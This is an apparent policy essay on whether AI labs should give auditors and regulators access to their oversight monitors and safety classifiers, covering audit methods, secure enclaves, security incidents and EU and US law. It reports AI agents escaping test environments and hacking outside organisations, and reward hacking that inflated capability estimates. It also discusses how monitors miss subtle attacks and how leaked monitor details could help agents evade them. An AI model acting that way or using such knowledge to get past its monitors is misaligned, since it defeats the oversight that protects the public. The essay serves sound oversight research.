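
In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access for evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and see its outputs but get minimal information about it. At AL2, they also get limited access to its internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and substantial information about how the lab built and tested it. At AL3, they get full access to its internals, can retrain it and receive comprehensive information.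 For a monitor, AL1 would show auditors its verdicts, AL2 would add its suspicion scores and instructions, and AL3 would add its weights or something equivalent. Scores are useful because they reveal near misses. A monitor that gives a dangerous record 0.49 when the cut-off is 0.50 needs a different fix from one that gives it 0.02.

But access to the model alone, at any level, would not show which records reach it or what happens to its flags. Charnock and colleagues report that during a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a gap in coverage that it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. They add that a copy of the system made for remote testing may not match the live one, which changes constantly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that many risks depend as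 much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. These points support on-site inspection more than handing over weights.

Brundage and colleagues argue that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders need experts to interpret them anyway. The January paper on access levels adds that an evaluator who could retrain models and examine safety classifiers would learn about the classifiers' weaknesses, and this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. That risk is a good reason not to publish, but it also counts against showing an auditor, and it applies to some facts far more than others. The exact wording of a monitor's instructions might help someone plan an evasion, but the average time between a flag and a human decision probably wouldn't.

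Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the small group is competent, honest and good at keeping secrets, and does the job better than alternatives such as a government inspectorate, which would also be a small group bound to secrecy. The people who make this argument also have a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and several signatories of the September letter run organisations that would do the evaluating. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask who would check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

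### What an auditor would do with a monitor

A lab might say that the monitor that reads its coding agents' records covers nearly everything and catches 90% of serious misconduct.

The auditor first compares the monitor's instructions with the lab's claim. If the lab says the monitor catches sabotage, but the instructions mention only data theft, the catch rate may describe a narrower task than the public believes. The auditor also checks what the monitor can read. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitors caught 80% of bad cases on average when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. If a lab measured its catch rate with the reasoning included, then left it out in daily use to save money, it would be quoting the catch rate of a different monitor from the one it uses.

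Next, the auditor writes 200 records of serious misconduct that nobody at the lab has seen, along with harmless records that look similar, and runs them all through the live system. Suppose the monitor flags 170 of the misconduct records (85%). With a sample of that size, the true catch rate on cases like these could be from about 80% to 90%, so the lab's figure is doubtful but not refuted. Testing four times as many cases would halve the uncertainty. The auditor uses the harmless records to estimate the false alarm rate.

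To measure coverage, the auditor needs a list of agent activity that does not come from the monitor, such as records of each agent's computing time. If an agent is on that list but not in the monitor's log, the monitor did not read its activity. The records can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research estimated that transcripts from the Hugging Face incident lacked around 10% of the agents' activity.

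Then the auditor re-grades a sample of old cases by hand, which should include flags that a later filter discarded. If the pipeline discards 100,000 flags a week and the auditor finds 2 real cases in a sample of 400, the best estimate is that 500 real cases a week never reach a person. Because that estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could be as low as 60 or as high as 1,800, but even 60 would be worth knowing about.

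Records that the monitor never flagged are harder to check, because misconduct among them should be very rare. If the auditor reads 3,000 at random and finds nothing, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about one in a thousand for the rate of misconduct, so a million unflagged records could still include 1,000 bad ones. A sensible auditor would therefore also read extra records that scored just below the cut-off and extra records from agents with access to weights or security systems. The auditor needs the scores and the list of permissions to select these records, which is one of the better practical arguments for deep access.

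All this takes time and money. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000, and two planned days on site became six. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. An auditor who does the same is using one oversight model to check another, and also has to re-grade a sample of its verdicts by hand.

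The report would give the catch rate with its range of uncertainty, the false alarm rate, the coverage, the date, and any request the lab refused. The auditor would tell the lab about specific faults so that it could repair them. The auditor would keep the test cases private to reuse them after the repair.

Most of these methods are familiar to the labs. OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and runs attack exercises. An auditor adds test cases that the lab did not choose and a willingness to publish bad results.

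### Rooms, devices and cooling-off periods

Supporters of access accept that it creates risks for the lab, and they have borrowed most of their safeguards from other industries. One is to match the depth of access to the stakes. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update to an existing model, AL2 for a large gain in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. Evaluators would use accounts that expire automatically and open only what their task requires, and the lab would log every file they opened.

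Working on site is meant to allow both more access and more security. Remote work often requires a lab to send login credentials over the internet, and a thief could steal them from a careless evaluator. On site, the lab can provide the room and the computers and decide what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues note that banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's computers and take no copies away.

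Supporters of these arrangements say less about the risks to the auditor. A lab that owns the auditor's laptop may be able to see the test cases before the auditor runs them. It may also be able to identify the auditor's sources, because logs kept to protect the lab's secrets can show which employees the auditor has been writing to.

Cooling-off periods can stop people from taking what they learned at a lab straight to a competitor. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with similar rules, embedded evaluators might in some respects pose less risk to a lab's secrets than its own staff, who may be free to move directly to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues want the waiting period to apply in both directions between labs and auditors, which makes sense because an auditor who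 hopes for a job at the lab has a reason to go easy on it. But waiting periods don't help when one organisation works inside two rival labs at once, as METR now does. The January paper warns that such evaluators could pass on know-how unintentionally.

Limits on redaction protect the public. The AI Evaluator Forum letter allows redactions only for a closed list of reasons, so a lab can't remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and the time limit should stop a lab from reviewing a report indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues mention an option much more generous to labs, an exit clause that lets a lab withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but readers would then mostly see the reports that labs were happy with.

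### Secure enclaves

Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret, because a lab that learns them can train the monitor to pass them, making the tests worthless. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy". One tool for it is a secure enclave, a sealed region of a computer's hardware whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

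The lab and the auditor first agree on a short program that will run the tests, and both sign it. The hardware measures the program as it loads and issues a signed fingerprint, so each side can confirm that exactly this program is running. The lab then sends in its monitor and the auditor sends in the test records, both encrypted. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts them, runs the tests and releases only the result both sides agreed to release.

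That result can be very small. For 500 test cases, it might be just the number of records flagged. A number from 0 to 500 carries less than 9 bits of information, so the lab can be confident that the auditor has learned almost nothing about how the monitor works. A verdict on each record would carry up to 500 bits, and many rounds of verdicts could show an auditor where the monitor's blind spots are. But the auditor needs those verdicts to tell the lab what to fix. The lab and the auditor have to settle this trade-off themselves, since the hardware will enforce whatever they choose.

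Google DeepMind has begun to try something similar. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. The pilot concerns benchmarks rather than monitors, but the privacy problem is much the same.

An enclave prevents the monitor from being copied, hides the test cases from the lab, and keeps either side from tampering with the result. Someone still has to compare the monitor inside with the live system to confirm that it is the one that reads the lab's records every day. The enclave also provides no information about coverage or the rest of the review pipeline. A probe that reads another model's internal state would need that model in the enclave as well, which makes the job much larger. Attackers can sometimes infer an enclave's secrets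 from side effects of its operation. According to the January paper, enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

An enclave is therefore a good way to measure a catch rate on private test cases, but it cannot replace a visit.

### The objection that access is not evidence

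Critics who want outside scrutiny still doubt that access will provide it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that after the labs' pledges, someone still has to make sure that the results are useful. An auditor can spend months inside a lab, read everything and still have only an impression to report.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system might overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of a monitor could fail in the same way if it covered only the coding agents, say, and the lab then told customers that independent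 experts had examined its monitoring.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Labs do not yet make structured, standard claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks the field cannot develop safety standards from opaque judgement while its methods are this uncertain. This is a problem for the idea of a small group bound to secrecy, because its conclusions would rest on evidence that other researchers could not examine.

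Supporters of access can fairly answer the complaint about vague results. Apollo's plan has auditors test stated claims instead of forming a general view, and assurance levels show how much the auditors accepted without checking. The September letter calls for the release of evidence as well as findings, and describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider transparency. Supporters could add that nobody can produce evidence about a lab's coverage or its discarded flags without some access.

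The reply to Cotra only partly succeeds. Monitors are easier to audit than most of what Cotra has in mind, because an auditor can already measure coverage, false alarm rates and review time. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on test cases that people wrote, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the behavior of a capable model that is trying to hide. An auditor who finds that a monitor misses half of the test cases has shown that the lab's claim is false, but learns much less if the monitor catches them all.

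## The case for keeping the models inside and reporting results

Opponents of sharing think labs should keep their oversight models inside the company and publish how well the models perform. They think the public needs to know how much misconduct a lab catches much more than how the lab catches it. Even a thorough inspection can leave an auditor unsure how well a monitor would work against a capable model that is trying to hide, so a lab may reasonably ask whether inspections are worth the risk.

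### What a lab stands to lose

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers only information and models that are meant for the public or ready for production, with deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Its contracts require testers to keep secret what they learn about its programming techniques, customers and research. Anthropic holds back some safety information partly because it could help malicious actors.

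That danger is clearest for safety classifiers, because anyone with an account can try to get a harmful request past one. Attackers now have to learn by trial and error, and each failed attempt gives the lab a chance to notice them and close the account. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test attacks in private. Fewer people try to get past a monitor of internal agents. The worry there is that a published description could end up in the training data of later models, so that an agent would know what its monitor looks for.

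Labs also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as how a company develops its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. An auditor on site can pick up both by accident, by overhearing a conversation or because staff say more in person than they would write in a document. A rival could also imitate an oversight model without its weights, by collecting enough of its verdicts and training another model to reproduce them. But labs don't treat everything about these systems as secret. OpenAI, for example, released Auto-review's code.

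Sharing could also compromise customers' privacy. A safety classifier's logs contain their conversations, and the records of internal agents may include customers' files as well as the company's own code and messages. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs screen material before sharing it, as research centres do with health records. Privacy is a good reason to guard the records but a weak reason to withhold the model, since an auditor can test a monitor on invented records. However, an auditor who wants to know whether the lab wrongly discarded real flags has to read the real records.

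A lab's lawyers may worry more that a court could obtain the auditor's notes. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which hired a consultant to investigate a data breach and was then ordered by a federal court to produce the consultant's report. If access remains voluntary, a lab that invites auditors takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues answer that labs will largely have to accept this, because an inspection can provide assurance only if it might also find something embarrassing. They suggest that auditors promise to warn the lab of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. OpenAI's contracts already require testers to try to limit such disclosures.

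Finally, each extra holder of a secret is another place to steal it from. Suppose that every organisation with a copy of a monitor has a 2% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. If only the lab has a copy, the yearly risk is 2%. If five evaluators have copies as well, and the risks are independent, it is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%

One careless evaluator could make the total much worse. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen login credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. But the calculation assumes that evaluators take copies away. If they work on the lab's computers in the lab's offices, the number of copies stays at one.

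### Leaks and security failures so far

No published account describes an evaluator leaking an oversight model or its instructions. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR first tested a lab's working monitors in March 2026 and very few people have had such access since. The incidents people cite in this debate mostly concern something else.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) explains that in March attackers stole a key to an AI company's public models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits. They found the key on a researcher's personal cloud server, where an app written with AI had a flaw that silently turned off its login check. METR was slow to notice because it often uses models heavily, the company had supplied the credits free, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

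The researcher had no access to sensitive data. A month earlier, in *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) had described strict controls under which most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. The attackers found a machine outside those controls, which is a common way for careful organisations to be breached.

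In early May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weak points and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished test data, which by mistake included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had found the bug or obtained any non-public data.

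METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, and it considers both near-misses. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. An outside security firm confirmed METR's findings about the March theft, but this account still comes from METR itself.

Both incidents are relevant to whether labs should share oversight models, though neither involved one. By May, METR had tested monitors at Anthropic and received confidential information from four labs, so it probably held details about monitoring that those labs would not want leaked. Such details would presumably belong in METR's most sensitive category of data. As far as METR knows, the attackers reached nothing in that category, and the data exposed by mistake came from the category below it.

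Anthropic's incidents are relevant only by analogy, because nobody leaked a secret. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed after the Hugging Face breach that its own models had reached the internet from misconfigured environments during cybersecurity tests and had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The incidents show that a test environment can fail without anyone noticing at first, and a lab might fear a similar failure if an evaluator ran its models elsewhere.

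A similar incident did happen at an evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test on 28 July 2026. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately disabled the models' safety classifiers and given the models internet access.

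This is closer to the subject, because AISI was allowed to run models without their usual safety classifiers. But examining an oversight model requires a different kind of access. An auditor can send test records to a monitor without giving a powerful agent free access to the internet.

The dispute at OpenAI concerns the lab's own staff. OpenAI dismissed two safety employees, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, along with Korbak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said it had found a pattern of misconduct. The company gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

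Korbak did make that link, saying OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI objected to her having accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three researchers said in a joint letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI denies that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out. In the letter, the researchers also deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring OpenAI's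 Astra model, and say they fear the company will use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access.

Monitoring is close to the centre of this dispute, but neither side has said publicly that details of an oversight model reached anyone who shouldn't have had them. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, it doesn't show that an auditor misused anything. A lab that shuts auditors out still employs people who know how its monitors work. The better lesson may be that a lab should write down what its staff are allowed to tell auditors, so that someone in Korbak's position doesn't have to guess.

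### Publishing performance instead

Instead of sharing an oversight model, a lab can publish the model's results in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. GovAI examined how far labs do this for offline monitoring, which reviews agents' actions after the fact. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything on the subject, and it concluded that outsiders could not assess how effective either company's system was overall.

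Anthropic's catch rate leaves out what the later filters discard, and OpenAI's comparison with its employees could make a very poor monitor look good. If agents misbehaved 500 times and employees noticed only the ten most blatant cases, a monitor that flagged those ten and 40 others would catch everything the employees noticed but miss 90% of the misconduct.

GovAI's five recommendations would fill these gaps. Labs would use realistic synthetic attacks and report the share of activity they monitor, the share of attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time to detection. The share that reaches human review is useful because it accounts for both the attacks the monitor misses and those the filters remove.

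Suppose a lab runs 1,000 synthetic attacks through its system. The monitor flags 90% of them, which is 900. The filters keep 70% of those, so 630 reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of the 630, which leaves 504:

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.504

The lab catches about half of the attacks.

To follow GovAI's advice, this lab would publish two of its figures: 63% of attacks reach human review, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. Readers could work out that reviewers escalate about 50% of all attacks, but not whether the monitor or the filters missed more of the rest. The lab could therefore report its results honestly without showing attackers where to concentrate.

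The full set of figures is more useful inside the lab. Improving the monitor's catch rate from 90% to 95% raises the lab's overall result only to 53%, while getting the filters to keep 85% of the flagged attacks instead of 70% raises it to 61%. A lab that publishes only the monitor's catch rate will be tempted to work on the monitor, because that is the number people see.

If the 80% for reviewers came from a separate set of easy cases rather than the attacks that survived the filters, the true result would be below 50%. Reviewers who know they are looking at test cases will probably read them more carefully than routine flags at the end of a long week, so the lab should add the attacks to the ordinary queue without warning. GovAI's list also has no figure for false alarms, which determine the length of that queue.

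Published figures go out of date, as audit findings do. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates its filters without measuring the effect on the catch rate.

Some of what GovAI asks for is clearly feasible, since Anthropic already publishes the share of traffic it samples in several categories of internal use. But readers can also see from those figures which activity the company watches least. A lab that worries about this could publish ranges and give its auditors the exact numbers.

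OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports on safeguards describe the behaviour or attack under test, the exact configuration of the safeguards, how the testers produced the attacks and how much effort they could spend. The strength of the attack is crucial, because a safeguard that withstands simple attempts may not withstand an expert with time and good tools. OpenAI makes some of this detail subject to security and confidentiality concerns, so labs have considerable room to withhold it.

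### The lab still chooses the test

Even a lab that followed all five of GovAI's recommendations would be evaluating its own monitor, and it could honestly report very different catch rates depending on its test cases. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of blatant attacks and 40% of subtle ones, its overall catch rate is 84% when four fifths of the test cases are blatant and about 68% when half are. If a capable model would attempt only subtle attacks, the figure that matters is 40%.

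Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of training reliably detected about 90% of known examples of reward hacking but did considerably worse in a harder test. Anthropic considers the harder test unrealistic. It may be right, but outsiders can't judge that well without examining the test cases. Anthropic does deserve credit for making both results public.

A lab can honestly report figures that overstate how well its monitor works. The people who write the test attacks often know the monitor well, and may have built it. They will tend to think of the same kinds of misconduct they thought of when they wrote its instructions.

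A headline figure can also depend on how reviewers score individual results. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, which METR first estimated could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking. METR could make that correction because it had records of what the model did, which a reader with only the first number would lack.

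### Safety cases and reviews of methods

Those who favor keeping the models inside can reply that outsiders may examine the lab's reasoning and methods without access to the monitor itself. The lab could present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A lab might claim, for example, that no agent could sabotage its research for more than a day without a person finding out. To support this, it would have to show that its monitors cover every agent able to do such damage, that they flag realistic attempts, that its filters don't discard those flags, and that reviewers respond within a day. It would also have to explain why it thinks its test attacks are realistic, which would give critics a specific argument to dispute.

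Anthropic (2025) published an early example of this approach, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report examines specific routes to disaster, such as a model that keeps running inside the company without permission, and discusses the safeguards against them, including offline monitoring of its coding agents. It also explains why Anthropic trusts its automated monitoring tools.

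METR reviewed that report. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and the reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. The reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, concluded in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. That review was not about monitoring, but a reviewer could reject a weak argument about a monitor in the same way.

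Reviewers can also improve a test before the lab relies on it by asking how staff wrote the attacks, reading a sample and pointing out missing kinds of misconduct. OpenAI used this sort of review for gpt-oss and hopes to use it elsewhere when outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves. That reason hardly applies to monitors, because a small team can write a few hundred test records. The case for having outsiders review a monitor's test instead of running one therefore has to depend on secrecy.

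In the best version of this approach, outsiders would write the attacks and the lab would run them, so its model and its customers' data would stay in-house. But the outsiders would have to trust the lab to be honest about which monitor it used and its staff to understand how that monitor is set up. If a configuration error keeps the monitor from covering some agents, the lab may report full coverage in good faith, and a reviewer who reads the safety case will find nothing wrong with the argument. METR found the gap in Anthropic's coverage by testing the system from the inside.

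## The case for giving regulators access by law

METR could find the gap in Anthropic's coverage only because Anthropic had given it access. Supporters of a legal right of access think outside scrutiny should not depend on a lab's permission. They want the power to examine labs' oversight models to belong to a public body whose staff would be legally bound to secrecy.

Supporters mainly argue that a lab can take back access it gives voluntarily. Apollo Research, for example, could only complain publicly when, by its account, OpenAI narrowed its project. A regulator in the same position could set a deadline and fine the company for missing it. Pledges such as the White House Accord have the same weakness as contracts, since nobody has clear power to enforce them.

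Voluntary access also tends to send auditors to the labs that need inspecting least, because a company that has switched off its monitor to save money has much more to lose from an inspection than a company with a good monitor. A duty on every lab would reach both kinds of company, and would spare labs willing to be inspected the legal disadvantage of volunteering.

### What the European Commission can demand

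The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators access by law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Claude, that can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to the most capable of these, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

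If the AI Office doubts a lab's claim that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, it can begin with a "structured dialogue", a conversation with the lab before any formal demand. If that isn't enough, the Commission can demand the records that the Act requires the lab to keep and "any additional information" needed to judge whether the lab is complying, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the lab can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

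*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of member states. The European Commission can then request access through an API, the interface that software developers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

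### From the March draft to the July regulation

Article 92 leaves open what "further appropriate technical means" might include. The European Commission proposed an answer in a draft regulation of 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

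The final version kept the draft's broad powers. The Commission may ask for access to a model's source code, its weights, and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may extend to every level the lab gives its own employees, and the lab must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. In its letter two months later, the AI Evaluator Forum asked labs to grant similar access voluntarily, without the fines that back the Commission's requests.

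The Commission may also have a lab disable any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk (2026) supported this in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Uuk was concerned that a lab could watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. The rule is harder to apply to a monitor, which would have nothing to read if the lab stopped recording the test agents' actions. The Commission would probably have to keep that logging on and take control of the records during the test.

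PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft as in effect allowing the Commission to have logging measures disabled "and removed"; the final text mentions only disabling them. A lab accused of breaking the rules now gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, up from 14. Independent experts must now declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had complained was missing from the draft.

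AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that employee-level access is an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". Employees at one lab may indeed be able to see much more than employees at another. But the Commission can also ask for specific items such as source code or weights, so a lab can't escape scrutiny by limiting what its own staff can see. The association wanted access limited to what is necessary and proportionate, but the final text requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is somewhat looser.

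### What the Code of Practice adds

Labs can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues prepared its safety chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's working groups. Signing is voluntary. According to PPC Land, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that committed to the Code, and Meta declined.

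Signatories to the Code must normally have independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk before releasing it. These evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which leaves labs and evaluators plenty of room to disagree. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A lab may go ahead without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

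Several of the Code's provisions apply fairly directly to oversight models. The Code counts monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as safety mitigations, and it requires evaluations to test how well mitigations work, including under attack. The more a lab relies on a mitigation to justify releasing a model, the more thorough the test must be. Since external evaluators work under the same requirements, a lab that relies on a safety classifier should let them test it.

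Before release, the lab also sends the AI Office a report that describes all its safety mitigations and their limitations. The report must explain how the lab uses the model in the "oversight" of other models, so a lab that uses its flagship model as a monitor should disclose this. The AI Office can get a more detailed description of the mitigations on request. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The lab may remove any details from the summary whose disclosure would make the mitigations less effective. The Code thus accommodates much of the case against publication while requiring disclosure to a regulator.

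### Is a monitor part of the model?

Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the July regulation refers to all the elements of that model needed for an evaluation. Neither provision mentions monitors or classifiers. A lab could argue that the Commission may examine the model the lab sells but not the separate models that monitor it.

This argument has some force. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as a user interface, and a filter looks like one of those components. A classifier that can only sort text into allowed and not allowed also isn't general-purpose. Article 92 mentions "internal safeguards" only as a subject for the dialogue that may come before a request. The legislators evidently had safeguards in mind but didn't add them to the access power.

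The Commission could answer that Article 92 exists partly to investigate systemic risks, and that it can't judge a model's risk without testing the safeguards meant to contain it. The July regulation covers hosting infrastructure and employees' access as well as the model's weights, and an employee's account may well give access to the monitoring tools. The Code treats versions with different safety mitigations as versions of the same model, which suggests that an evaluation also covers the protected version. But the Code can't override the Act's definitions. Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that its powers cover models both with and without their guardrails, but the final article on access doesn't.

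The strength of the Commission's case probably depends on how the lab built the oversight model. It is strongest for a probe that reads the protected model's internal state, like the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, because anyone with full access to the model's internals while it runs can already see what the probe reads.

Some monitors are general-purpose models given special instructions, as OpenAI's Auto-review is. If the lab also sells that model in the EU, the Commission can request access to it as a general-purpose model. The Commission would also need the instructions and the cut-off, which it could demand as information under Article 91.

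Regulators would find it harder to get access to a separate safety classifier through Article 92, but recent amendments to the Act may give them another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026. They put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and let it order the company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to," those systems. A chatbot and its safety classifier together seem to be such a system. Officials can also inspect the company's premises, copy records and question staff.

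The AI Office can use this second route only to enforce the Act's rules on AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. But the Act's ban on certain systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026. Whether the ban covers a system can depend on whether it has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures", so an investigator would have good reason to test its safety classifier. However, officials may enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

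Monitors of a lab's internal agents are the hardest case. An agent that writes code for its own developer in California probably hasn't been put on the European market or into service there, so the second route is unlikely to help. The Commission would have to argue that the monitor matters to the systemic risk of a model the lab sells. The Code supports this argument to some extent, because it lists loss of human control as a systemic risk and its provisions on managing risk cover development as well as the period after release.

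The Commission already faces a similar question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents in late November.

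Even if the labs won the argument about Article 92, the Commission could still demand information about their monitors under Article 91, as long as it needed the information to judge compliance. It could ask for the monitors' instructions, test results and coverage. The labs would then have to give the Commission a detailed written account, and the dispute would be about whether officials could test the monitors for themselves.

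### California, New York and Congress

American state laws require labs to report but don't give officials a right to test anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent its oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety.

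A California official could learn from these documents that a lab relies on a monitor and considers the remaining risk low, but couldn't send the monitor any test records. The reporting duty also didn't cover the Hugging Face breach.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The shorter deadline is useful, but a lab can't report an agent's misconduct if its monitor misses it and no person sees it either.

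A federal right of access would most likely have to come from Congress. Members introduced one bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026, but a bill gives officials no access unless it becomes law.

### What the British and American institutes have received

Two government institutes have seen oversight models without any legal power to demand them: the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

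The work soon extended to safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the two institutes early versions of its safety classifiers, the scores those classifiers assigned, and systems with different levels of protection. OpenAI said it had given AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and the chain of thought of its safety-monitoring models. The institutes found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their systems.

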